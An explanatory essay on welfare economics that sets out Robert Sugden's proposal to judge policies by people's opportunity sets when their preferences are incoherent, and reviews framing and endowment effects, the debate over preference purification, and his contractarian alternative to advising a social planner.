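# Judging Welfare by Opportunity When Preferences Are Incoherent

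## Incoherent choices and the problem they pose for judging welfare

Welfare economics compares policies and institutions by how well off they leave people. For most of the past century, economists have counted a person as better off the more she gets of what she prefers. This measure needs settled preferences, but since the late 1970s behavioural economists, who study how people actually make decisions, have gathered evidence that many people lack them. People choose differently when the options are worded differently, and they make a plan in the evening and drop it the next afternoon. In response, Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, proposes to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they leave people, which does not require anyone's preferences to be coherent.

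### Preferences, choices and Pareto optimality

To economists, a preference is a ranking. Ruth prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea higher, whatever her reasons. The standard theory assumes that each person ranks all the outcomes that matter to her economically, and that her preferences are coherent, meaning stable, consistent with one another and unaffected by irrelevant features of the context. If Ruth ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, she also ranks tea above water, whichever drink the menu lists first. Sugden also calls such preferences integrated.

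Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so economists infer it from behaviour. If Ruth takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same price, economists say she has a revealed preference for tea. They can check this inference against her other choices. If she later takes coffee when tea is still available at the same price, no single ranking that puts one drink above the other can account for both choices.

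Economists treat choices as evidence of welfare partly for historical reasons. The first neoclassical economists, as Sugden recounts in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* (2025), assumed that people maximise utility and took utility to be a measure of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto and his followers doubted that anyone could measure pleasure on a proper scale or compare one person's pleasure with another's. They kept the word "utility" but used it to mean only a number that records where an option stands in someone's ranking. Choices then count as evidence of welfare under two assumptions, which Fumagalli describes as common in the field in *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022): that economists can reliably infer preferences from choices, and that a person is better off the more her preferences are fulfilled, a standard known as preference satisfaction. The approach also appealed on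 moral grounds, because economists who go by what people choose need not tell them what is good for them.

Giving up comparisons of welfare between people left economists unable to rank many policies. Suppose Ruth has a chocolate bar, Sam has a coffee mug, and each would rather have what the other has. We can tell that a swap would make both better off without knowing who would gain more. An allocation is Pareto optimal, or Pareto efficient, when any change that made one person better off would make somebody else worse off. But most policies help some people and hurt others, and the Pareto principle doesn't rank these, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the principle by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. Cost-benefit analysis uses a similar test when it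 adds up what people would pay for a project. All these methods start from what people prefer.

Within its limits, the apparatus gave economists an argument for markets. In a competitive equilibrium, roughly, each good trades at a single price at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell. The First Fundamental Theorem of welfare economics establishes that, in an idealised economy, every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal. Sugden points out that economists use preferences in this argument both to explain what people choose and to judge the result. This builds in a presumption in favour of free choice. It is one reason economists who want to cut emissions tend to favour a carbon tax, which lets each person decide what to give up, over a list of prohibitions.

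### Choices that reverse

The argument holds only if people choose consistently, and they often don't. Psychologists have used one task to study this since 2006, and *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* describes it in detail. An experimenter shows a participant £50 and tells her that she cannot keep all of it. She has four seconds to choose between a sure option and a gamble. The gamble gives her a 40 per cent chance of keeping the whole £50 and a 60 per cent chance of losing it, so it is worth £20 on average. The sure option reads "keep £20" in some rounds and "lose £30" in others. Both wordings leave her with £20, and the gamble is the same in every round.

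A coherent chooser would treat the two versions alike. *All framing effects are not created equal* reports a study, using sums from ¥25 to ¥100, in which participants took the gamble 42.3 per cent of the time when the wording was positive and 53.8 per cent when it was negative. The majority choice therefore switched from the sure thing to the gamble. The same people faced both wordings, so a difference between two groups cannot explain the gap. But the net shift was only about eleven points, so the wording may have had no effect on many participants' choices.

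Choice is context-dependent when people choose differently between the same options because of framing, order, mood or the other options present. Framing became famous through a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman posed in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme. When that programme is described as "400 people will die", they tend to choose the risky one.

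A good objection to this evidence is that the wording is ambiguous. "200 people will be saved" does not state what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean "at least 200". "400 people will die" might likewise mean "at least 400". Someone who reads the sentences this way faces different options under the two wordings, so choosing differently is not incoherent. Earlier experiments seemed to support the objection, because the effect usually vanished when the experimenters described both programmes completely. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults, assigning extra participants to the fully described versions, and still found a framing effect. Ambiguity may well account for part of the classic result, since the size of the effect depends heavily on which details the wording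 includes, but it does not account for all of it.

Not every famous anomaly has replicated. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman (2025) reran 17 classic problems about how people sort money into separate mental budgets. They found support for 11, mixed support for three and none for the other three. That is a respectable record, but a critic of the preference standard should rely on the effects that replicate.

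In a classroom experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave each student in one session a coffee mug and shortly afterwards offered to exchange it for a chocolate bar. In another session, the students received the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug. Sugden reports that 89 per cent of the first group kept the mug and 90 per cent of the second kept the chocolate. If the two groups were alike, at least 79 per cent of such students would have kept whichever item they were given (89 plus 90, minus 100). A few may have been indifferent and not bothered to trade, but it is hard to believe that four in five were.

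Preferences can change with time as well as with wording. On Monday evening a traveller resolves to eat only fruit and yoghurt on her journey. On Tuesday her connecting flight is late, and she is tired and bored. She smells baking from a cinnamon bun counter and buys a bun. By Wednesday she may or may not regret it. The bun counter comes from *Nudge*, the 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who treat it as a case of temptation overcoming good intentions. Sugden retells the story from the traveller's side. Before the delay she may have had no preference about what to eat if a flight ran late. Her desire for the bun is new, and the smell may have helped to create it, but the bun is still what she wants at the time.

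### Why the preference standard loses its verdict

Suppose that Ruth and Sam are both like the typical student in Knetsch's classroom. If Ruth starts with the mug and Sam with the chocolate, neither wants to swap, so by their own preferences this allocation is better for both of them than the reverse. If Ruth starts with the chocolate and Sam with the mug, again neither wants to swap, so this second allocation is better for both of them than the first. Each allocation is therefore a Pareto improvement on the other, and an economist's judgment of which one serves Ruth and Sam better depends on which one is taken as the starting point.

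Incoherent choices are also a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the amounts people would pay. If the amount a person would pay for something depends on how the question describes it, or on whether she already owns it, then the total depends on these things too.

The axioms of rational choice theory require Ruth to have some fixed ranking of mugs and chocolate, or to be indifferent, but they allow any ranking. So even if she ought to be consistent, an economist can't use the axioms to decide which of her two choices to disregard. The traveller's case is equally hard, because both her plan and her purchase have some claim to be what she prefers. She made Monday's plan calmly but did not foresee the delay. When she made Tuesday's purchase, she knew exactly where she was and how she felt, but she was tired and the counter smelled good.

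The preference standard still works where a person would pick the same option under every description and in every mood. Hardly anyone will turn down £20 for £10, however the offer is worded. Some economists hoped that the remaining cases would prove marginal, arguing that anomalies from the laboratory should fade once people have money at stake and a chance to learn from experience. According to Sugden, this defence grew weaker as evidence from experiments and real markets showed the same patterns among people with both incentives and practice. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), Sugden calls the failures of the conventional theory systemic. If he is right, economists cannot set aside the cases where preferences are incoherent.

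### Correcting the preferences or changing the standard

Most economists who take the evidence seriously keep preference satisfaction as the standard but correct for choices they regard as mistaken, a programme known as behavioural welfare economics. Mitrouchev, in *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference* (2019), describes it as the mainstream view of what behavioural findings mean for normative economics. The programme's characteristic method, preference purification, reconstructs the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of information, attention, reasoning or self-control. If the traveller bought the bun only because her self-control failed, her purified preference is for the yoghurt, and a policy that steers her towards yoghurt makes her better off.

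Sugden (2019), in *The community of advantage*, relates that Colin Camerer and his co-authors proposed in 2003 to treat imperfect rationality much as economists already treat imperfect competition, as one more reason why markets fail and regulation might help. The approach appeals to economists because they can keep their existing methods and apply them to corrected preferences. But it needs a theory of what the corrected preferences are and a way to discover them. Even with both, satisfying preferences can conflict with freedom of choice, because a person may keep turning down what she "really" prefers. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, regards Sugden's critique of attempts to correct preferences as powerful, but looks for a way to keep preferences in welfare economics without the paternalism.

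Sugden's own response is to judge welfare by a person's opportunity set rather than her preferences. The set is all the options from which she is free to choose one. At the airport, the traveller's set contains the yoghurt, the bun and going without. The set was the same on Monday, when she meant to have the yoghurt, and will be the same on Wednesday, even if she then wishes she had. An economist can describe the set without knowing what she wants, and can count it as an improvement when a new stall adds an option.

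Judging these experiments by opportunity instead of preference removes the contradiction. In both of Knetsch's sessions, each student could leave with a mug or a chocolate bar. Under both wordings of the £50 task, the participant could have £20 or the gamble. She chooses differently under the two wordings, but her opportunities are the same, so on Sugden's standard the value of what the experimenter offered her is also the same. However, comparing opportunity sets alone cannot settle every choice. If a teacher can hand out only mugs or only chocolate, with no exchanges, neither set of options contains the other, so the comparison does not show which to buy.

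Sugden came to the idea from earlier work on liberty. In 1982 he and Peter Jones argued that a measure of someone's freedom should not depend on her actual preferences, and in 1985 he defined a person's protected sphere of private choice by her opportunities. Around 2000, by Sugden's own account, he began to look for a normative economics compatible with the behavioural findings and decided to see how far he could get without the concept of preference. The first finished result was *The opportunity criterion* (2004), which models an economy where rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers who are not rational, and proves that the equilibrium passes a test of opportunity. The formal criterion has since changed. Sugden and Ben McQuillin extended the approach in 2012 to people whose preferences shift over time, and in 2016 he published a critique of preference purification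 with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. Sugden brought this work together in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), whose title borrows John Stuart Mill's phrase for the mutual benefits of trade.

A few others have taken up the idea. Van Emmerick and Dold, for example, recommend it in *Opportunity, not Welfare* as a new foundation for the economic analysis of law. But Sugden concedes that his approach has remained "a minority taste", which he says has not surprised him. He was surprised, though, by how readily his fellow behavioural economists came to treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes. In the 1980s and 1990s, they had disputed that view when their mainstream opponents used it to explain the anomalies.

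## Preference purification and the inner rational agent objection

An economist who calls a choice a mistake needs an account of what the correct choice would have been. Preference purification is supposed to provide one by removing the effects of error from people's actual choices.

### From conflicting choices to a purified preference

The procedure starts from choices that conflict. In a 1998 field experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. They varied the time of day at which people chose and the time of day at which the snack would arrive. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon rather than after lunch. They were presumably hungrier by then, but today's hunger is a poor reason to want a different snack next week.

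Next, the economist classifies some of these choices as errors. Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Suppose she decides that hunger distorted the afternoon choices. She sets them aside and reconstructs the workers' preferences from the rest, which favour apples. Finally, she measures welfare by these preferences. By that measure, a canteen that gets people to eat more apples makes them better off "as judged by themselves", in Thaler and Sunstein's phrase.

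The conclusion depends almost entirely on which choices are classified as mistakes. Another economist could say that people who have just had lunch forget how much they will want a filling snack, and set aside that half of the data instead.

In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a statistical way to make the correction. They imagine a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The physician fits cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, to the answers. In this model, people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p), and losses count for more than equal gains. The physician then changes the weights back to the true probabilities, removes the extra allowance for losses, and chooses according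 to expected utility theory. This is the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and it values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) try this method on the Allais paradox, in which a person chooses first between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4.

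| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2 and then gamble 4 over gamble 3. Let the utility of nothing be zero, the utility of $500,000 be u and the utility of $2,500,000 be v. On expected utility theory, gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if u > 0.10v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10v. This is also the condition for gamble 3 to be better than gamble 4, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4.

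Cumulative prospect theory can explain the popular pattern if w(1) − w(0.99) is sufficiently greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10). Roughly, the step from a 99 per cent chance to certainty feels larger than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would treat that feeling as a bias and set both differences to 0.01, which removes the conflict.

But it is unclear what error the person made. She knew all the probabilities, because the experimenter told her. If she has just read that an outcome has a 1 per cent chance and you ask her how likely it is, she will say 1 per cent. As Infante and colleagues put it, she has chosen as if she held false beliefs about the odds, but that doesn't mean she held any.

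### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent reasons perfectly and has coherent preferences. The shell gives it poor information, introduces errors into its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. An economist who purifies someone's preferences is trying to work out what the inner agent prefers.

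In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden explain that by the inner agent they mean only a capacity that purification assumes. Someone with this capacity would arrive at coherent preferences if she reasoned without error. No behavioural economist believes that people literally have a rational agent inside them, and the critics don't accuse anyone of believing this.

The critics imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he has Joe's feelings, so he too is drawn to whatever is at the front. If the fruit were better all things considered, he would realize this and take it. But perhaps neither the facts nor what Joe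 cares about settles how much pleasure is worth giving up for health. In that case, SuperReasoner can take the item at the front without making any error in reasoning, and his choices would depend on context just as Joe's do.

A defender of purification might insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent the missing preference. An economist could not discover which preference he would invent, and it would be odd to call it Joe's.

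Preference purification also faces a psychological objection. Prominent items attract attention, and people give more weight to what they attend to. This is enough to explain both why Joe takes the cake on Monday and why he takes the fruit on Tuesday. An economist who adds that Joe was right on Tuesday and wrong on Monday explains nothing more about his behaviour. Kahneman had already pointed out in 1996 that coherent choices need a psychological explanation as much as incoherent ones do.

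Some economists look for the inner agent in the distinction between a fast, automatic system of thought and a slow, reflective one. But slow, reflective thinking need not be coherent. Infante and colleagues add that the reflective system evolved later, on top of the automatic one. It may therefore mostly help with problems that the automatic system cannot handle, and may not be able to make a whole decision alone.

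These arguments don't prove that error-free reasoning would leave people's preferences incoherent. Someone might still describe a kind of reasoning that yields coherent preferences and show that people are capable of it. But economists who propose to overrule choices on the basis of such reasoning should be the ones to describe it. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, reports that Sunstein's answer is "brisk": in the cases that matter, people are so obviously making errors that nobody needs a definition of error. That may be true of some cases, but it doesn't resolve Joe's.

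### Bernheim and Rangel's narrower test

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel assume much less. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, they replace the usual idea of revealed preference with unambiguous choice. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this relation contains no cycles, so an economist can use it to look for a best option.

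Before applying the relation, the economist discards choices that rest on mistakes. As Thoma explains, Bernheim now sets two conditions for a mistake. The person must have misunderstood her options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with information she had, and she would have chosen something else without the misunderstanding. If the remaining choices conflict, the economist leaves the options unranked. So if Joe knows what cake and fruit are and picks whichever is in front, the method doesn't determine which is better for him.

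Sugden grants that leaving such conflicts unresolved does not involve an inner agent. He objects to the first stage, where the economist decides which choices to discard, and he discusses two of Bernheim's examples.

In one example, Norma chooses between a yellow box and a red box. She has been told that the yellow box contains pears and the red box apples, but she misremembers, thinks the yellow box contains bananas, and takes it. She would have taken the red box if she had looked inside, so the method counts it as better for her. This correction seems harmless because the economist needs to know only what the boxes contain and which one Norma chooses when she can see the contents, without a theory of what she ought to want.

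The other example is an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi, who were concerned that people invest badly because they don't understand compound interest. They presented investments in matched pairs and asked participants what each was worth to them today. One investment in each pair was described by its payout ($a returns $b after t periods) and the other by its interest rate ($a earns r per cent per period, compounded and paid at the end). Both investments in a pair paid the same final sum, so b = a(1 + r/100)^t.

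Suppose the investment is $100 at 6 per cent a year for 12 years, which pays about $201. Someone who understands compound interest will see that "$201 in 12 years" and "6 per cent for 12 years" describe the same thing, and will value them equally however patient she is. Someone who simply adds $6 a year will expect $172, and may well value the investment less when she hears only the rate. If a participant shows that she misunderstands compound interest, the researchers treat her valuation of the payout version as the correct one.

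Sugden accepts that the two investments are equivalent and that a person who values them differently is inconsistent, but he disputes which valuation is correct. Payouts and rates of return are two ways of summarising the same cash flow, and investment firms commonly advertise both. He compares them to two languages, neither more correct than the other. Norma may never have divided the problem into a factual part (how much will I get?) and a personal part (how much is that worth to me now?). If she hasn't, there may be no belief about the payout for an economist to correct.

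The arithmetic partly supports him. A person who ignores compounding and hears that $100 becomes $201 in 12 years will think she is earning about 8.4 per cent a year. If she judges investments by their rates, the payout version is the one that misleads her.

Bernheim (2021) replies to Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*. On this experiment, he says that the researchers assume only that Norma cares about how much money she pays now and receives later. He also suggests testing whether she would pay to learn the final payout when told only the rate, but pay nothing to learn the rate when told the payout. If so, her behavior would show which description she relies on, and the case would look much more like the fruit boxes. This seems a good answer for anyone who passes the test, but the original inference was made without that evidence. Failing to understand compound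 interest doesn't by itself show how someone values an investment.

### Coherence without an inner agent

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks economists can sometimes identify a purified preference without supposing that anyone has an inner agent. He describes a man who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. From this, Hausman concludes that health and appearance matter more to the man than sweets do, and that he would choose fruit over cake if he were not making a mistake.

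Infante and colleagues reply by describing the man in more detail. Joe cares about his health, but he also cares about small pleasures and thinks a person can follow his resolutions too rigidly. He regrets buying the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If we asked Joe which mood shows his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time. The reply is effective against treating regret as a general guide to what people really prefer, because people usually express regret in one mood. Hausman's conclusion would be much safer for a man who regretted his binges in every mood, even at the counter.

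Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. But it is hard to say what an unbiased presentation would be. Experimenters can ask someone to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some pairs of options people systematically choose one and put a higher price on the other.

The philosopher Lukas Beck has worked out the most detailed alternative to the inner agent. He uses a structural conception of rationality, on which a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. Her purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes fit together but were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. No hidden process of reasoning has to produce these preferences, so the objection that the inner agent lacks a psychological basis does not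 apply.

But there may be several equally close versions. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. She could become consistent by giving up the cake or by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Beck would choose between these by appealing to the commonplace that health is generally good for people. He treats preferences as evidence of welfare, so he can use other evidence too. But the main attraction of the preference standard was that the economist relied only on the woman's own judgement, and Beck's approach gives that up.

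Thoma tries to preserve that attraction. If purified preferences are states of mind people already have, then everyone who makes the Allais choices is acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, they may be irrelevant to people as they are. Someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read, but that is no reason to take away an ignorant person's books. Thoma instead starts from the desires a person has now, such as wanting her food to be cheap, healthy and tasty, and asks what sound reasoning from those desires would support.

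On this view, Bernheim and Rangel's method makes sense. If a customer never takes liquorice when another snack is available, the other snacks probably serve her desires better. If she switches between chocolate and bananas, her desires may not favour either, and the economist should leave the two unranked. Sugden answers that the underlying desires may be just as sensitive to context as the choices are. Joe cares more about his health at the mirror and more about pleasure at the counter. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive a complete ranking from people's desires, but less so for Thoma, who can treat shifting desires as one more reason to leave options unranked. Economists will then be able to make fewer welfare judgments.

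Fumagalli (2025) gives the most recent general defence in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He gives up the idea that welfare depends on what a person would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. His standard is the satisfaction of informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement, and which may be partly inconsistent. Like Beck, he points out that conditions of information and consistency apply to preferences themselves and not to the way people form them. He adds that people often want to revise circular (intransitive) choices once they notice them. This is evidence that people value consistency, but it doesn't establish which of the choices an economist should revise on their behalf.

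Fumagalli is more persuasive when he argues that inconsistent people can still have preferences within limits. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found in 1990 that students with a mug to sell put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Imagine one person who gives both figures. We can't say exactly what the mug is worth to her, but on either figure she gains if she gets it for $2 and loses if she pays $8. If she pays $5, she gains on the higher figure and loses on the lower one. An economist can report all of this without deciding which figure is her true valuation.

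### When welfare has no precise value

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that a person's welfare may be indeterminate within some range, and that this would undermine purification even if expected utility theory were the correct account of rationality. This challenges a possible reply from defenders of purification, that the mug has some exact value to its owner even if economists cannot find it.

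Thoma's examples concern renting a flat. Flat C is small and close to nature, with a medium commute. Flat D is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute. Flat E is large, with a long commute and nature at a medium distance. Suppose a renter prefers whichever of two flats is better on more of the three features. She then prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. An estate agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could keep collecting fees until she stopped switching.

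Even if she ought to adopt a consistent ranking, expected utility theory is compatible with several. Her own attitudes may not settle which one to adopt, because she may have no exact view of how much space is worth how many minutes on a train. The fallacy is to infer that her welfare already has a precise measure from the fact that she ought to have precise preferences. Calling her indifferent between C and D doesn't help either. If she were indifferent, a flat like D but slightly larger would have to be better than C, and she may be no surer about that.

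In the Allais gambles, too, a person who chose 1 and 4 could become consistent by switching to the cautious pair, 1 and 3, or to the bolder pair, 2 and 4. Thoma hypothesizes that often no fact about that person's psychology determines which pair better reflects their attitude to risk.

When people's attitudes are too imprecise to determine what they prefer, an economist who picks a preference for them will probably be guided by her own values. Thoma sees this in writing on nudging, where economists tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier option, and in statistical corrections that treat people as closer to risk-neutral. There may be good reasons to favour health, but an economist who relies on them is measuring something other than people's own view of their interests, and should say so. Thoma would subject such judgements to democratic control. The alternative is to accept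 incomplete rankings of welfare, as Bernheim and Rangel do. How often economists would then be unable to rank a person's options depends on how imprecise people's attitudes are, which the argument doesn't establish.

### Errors that economists can still correct

Even the critics allow some corrections. In some retail energy markets, suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues think it reasonable to call these choices mistakes. We can assume that customers would rather pay less for a given amount of energy, and anyone can rank the tariffs by their final price, but we have no similar ranking of apples and Mars bars.

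They also allow a more modest use of purification, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment has to assign every job seeker to one home, although some have two and some have none. She makes a workable classification without claiming to have discovered where they truly live. Bleichrodt's physician could likewise fit a consistent model to a patient's contradictory answers. The patient needs a treatment, and the model may be the best available guide, so long as nobody describes it as what the patient really wanted.

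The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that people whose choices vary with context have a single coherent set of preferences, which economists can recover and use to overrule some of those choices. It is much weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, whose method can correct a demonstrable misunderstanding of fact and leave other conflicts between choices unresolved. Bernheim and two co-authors have applied this method to default options in American pension plans. Thoma concludes that the failure of purification doesn't justify Sugden's more radical step of giving up on ranking outcomes altogether, and adds that Sugden's opportunity criterion also leaves many comparisons open. That seems right, so Sugden needs a positive reason to judge arrangements by people's options. He looks for it in a different view of whom economists are supposed to advise.

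## Advising citizens rather than a benevolent planner

When economists argue that "we should" tax carbon, or put the fruit at the front of the cafeteria counter, they are usually addressing an imaginary decision-maker who wants what is best for everyone and has the power to bring it about. They call this figure the social planner. The economist James Buchanan preferred the term "benevolent despot", and credited Knut Wicksell with first objecting to advising one.

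In *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, Sugden (2013) compares two views of whom welfare economics should address. The conventional view is that it should address a planner. Sugden's own view is contractarian. He recommends arrangements to citizens as people who could agree to them for mutual benefit, with each citizen judging her own benefit.

A planner asks which outcome is best overall, and may have to weigh Ruth's gain against Sam's loss. Ruth and Sam each ask only what they themselves would get out of an arrangement. As Thoma (2020) explains in *Wellbeing and human development*, Sugden wants more than a government that stays neutral between different ideas of a good life. Even a perfectly neutral planner would be the wrong person to advise, because each citizen needs to see for herself that a policy serves her interests.

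If people's preferences are coherent, it may hardly matter whom the economist advises. When Ruth and Sam each prefer what the other has, a planner would approve of a swap and both of them would agree to it. Sugden notes in *What should economists do now?* that economists can read the Pareto principle as a planner's judgement or as something that everyone would accept.

The two readings differ when Ruth and Sam are like Knetsch's students, who mostly kept whichever item they were given. A planner who must decide who gets the mug needs to know what they really prefer, and so faces all the problems of preference purification. An economist advising Ruth and Sam doesn't need to know this. She can tell them both that being free to swap is worthwhile, in case they ever want to.

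Sugden's distrust of the planner's viewpoint goes back to a debate about liberty in the 1970s. Amartya Sen had proposed that, in some private matters, society should rank outcomes the way the person concerned ranks them. In Sugden's example, Annie wants to marry Bill. Bill would rather they stayed friends, but he would rather marry Annie than see her marry Charlie, who is about to propose. So Bill proposes, and Annie accepts. Bill would have preferred that nobody married, and whether he stays single is surely his own business. On Sen's condition, society should rank "nobody marries" above "Annie marries Bill", and it has failed to respect Bill's liberty by letting the wedding happen. But nobody forced Bill to propose. Sugden concludes that liberty depends on what people are free to offer, accept and refuse, regardless of how anyone ranks the results.

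### From Wicksell's public goods to Buchanan's markets

In 1896 Wicksell applied the idea of agreement to taxes. Suppose three neighbours are considering a street lamp that costs £900. It is worth £600 to Ann, £400 to Ben and £200 to Cass. A planner would add up these values, find that the total of £1,200 is more than the cost, and buy the lamp. If the planner splits the bill equally, Cass pays £300 for something worth £200 to her.

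Wicksell considered the lamp and the bill together. If Ann pays £450, Ben £300 and Cass £150, all three gain, so they could all agree. If the lamp cost £1,300, no division of the bill would leave everyone better off, and they should do without it. The neighbours must also pay their shares. A planner might be satisfied that the winners could compensate Cass, but Cass has no reason to agree unless they do.

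But Ann has a reason to pretend the lamp is worth less to her than it really is, so that the others pay more. And if everyone must agree, anyone can hold out for a better deal. Wicksell's test is therefore easier to use as a standard for judging a tax than as a voting rule for a large country.

Buchanan built on Wicksell's idea in the 1950s, and in 1962 he and Gordon Tullock extended it to politics in *The Calculus of Consent*. They treated collective decisions as a many-person version of market exchange, in which everyone could expect to gain. Sugden shares this view of cooperation but questions their suggestion that markets work as if everyone had to consent. A sale needs the consent of only the buyer and seller, even though it may change the prices other people face.

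Buchanan thought it was a mistake to ask how well the market achieves a goal that an economist has chosen for society. He described the market as the institution through which people make voluntary exchanges, and added, "That is all there is to it." He thought of citizens as principals and government as their agent, like a client and her lawyer. A client can reasonably object if her lawyer ignores her instructions because he has worked out what she truly prefers. Buchanan worried that once economists separated people's preferences from their choices, somebody would claim to know those preferences better than the people themselves. Sugden thinks behavioural welfare economics has since proved him right.

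A citizen can also want an option that she has no present desire to use. Sugden reports that over five years he had hundreds of chances to choose between coffee and Coke, and as far as he could remember he never chose Coke. He would still like it to be available, because he can imagine wanting one someday. A planner might predict that he will never choose Coke and infer that removing it from the menu would not harm him, but he doesn't need to show that this prediction is wrong in order to want the option.

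Sugden disagrees with Buchanan about why people should want such freedom. In a 1979 paper, Buchanan argued that people want liberty so that they can become the person they want to become. Sugden recalls that when he went to university at 18, he was excited to be free of his parents and teachers but had no plan to improve his own preferences. Buchanan's argument would have given him no reason to value that freedom. An economist who advises citizens can use only reasons they accept, so the more philosophy she builds into her case, the fewer people she can persuade. Sugden's own premise that people want more opportunity also limits whom he can persuade, although far more people probably accept it.

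### Recommending a larger pension

Sugden illustrates this kind of advice with the example of a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan. She cares how much her pension will buy, but has little idea what she will want at 70 or 80. She might take a world cruise, pay for care if she develops dementia, help her children buy a home, or leave the money to a charity that finds homes for stray dogs. Without knowing which she will choose, a financial adviser can tell her that a larger pension is in her interest, other things being equal.

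The adviser has only observed that a larger pension will allow his client to do everything a smaller one would, and more. He has not judged that cruises are good for her, or that what she does with the money has no moral importance. Sugden says that "interest" and "advantage" in his theory refer only to this wider opportunity. He wants economists to advise citizens about markets in the same way, by pointing out what markets would enable them to do, whatever they turn out to want.

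This is also how opportunity can come before welfare without being more important. The client may care only about her happiness in old age, or her health, or her grandchildren. She will use her pension to pursue these things, and she can want a bigger pension before she has decided among them.

The example is persuasive, but it relies on the condition "other things being equal". If two plans each cost £200 a month and carry the same risk, but one pays £1,000 a month in retirement and the other pays £900, the adviser can recommend the first to anyone. If the larger pension costs £250 a month, the client has to give up some options now to have more later, and the adviser can't tell her whether that is worthwhile without asking what she wants. Many economic policies are like the second case. The example shows that some advice doesn't depend on a person's preferences, but it doesn't show how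 much of economic policy such advice can cover.

### Whether voluntary exchange can justify itself

Sunstein (2021), in *Voluntary agreements*, objects that welfare matters most, meaning the kinds of lives people are able to have, and that a practice isn't justified merely because it is voluntary. He accepts that there are good reasons to protect people's agreements. But people may agree to things because they lack information, have behavioural biases, or have learned to want little after having had little. In such cases he sees reason to help them, if necessary with mandates and bans.

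Sugden replies that this is how things look to a moral observer deciding whether other people's choices deserve respect. He is instead advising people who want to know what markets can do for them. Like a pension adviser, he doesn't need a theory of the good life to do this, and he doesn't claim that voluntary exchange has ultimate moral value.

The reply explains why an economist can recommend markets to citizens without first settling what welfare is. But Sunstein's question remains, because a citizen can ask it about herself. She may later wonder whether a loan she agreed to did her any good, or ask in advance to be protected from the next one.

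Sunstein has more sympathy for the kind of contract that the philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, what talents they would have, or what they would want from life. Sunstein finds this thought experiment instructive because it hides morally irrelevant facts that might distort people's judgement.

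Sugden thinks Rawls's contracting parties resemble the inner rational agent. In both cases, a theorist strips away much of an actual person's psychology and asks what the remaining reasoner would choose. The people in Sugden's contract, by contrast, know who they are and what they own. But he takes from Rawls the ideas that society is a cooperative venture for mutual advantage and that its principles must be ones that people with ordinary psychology will keep to.

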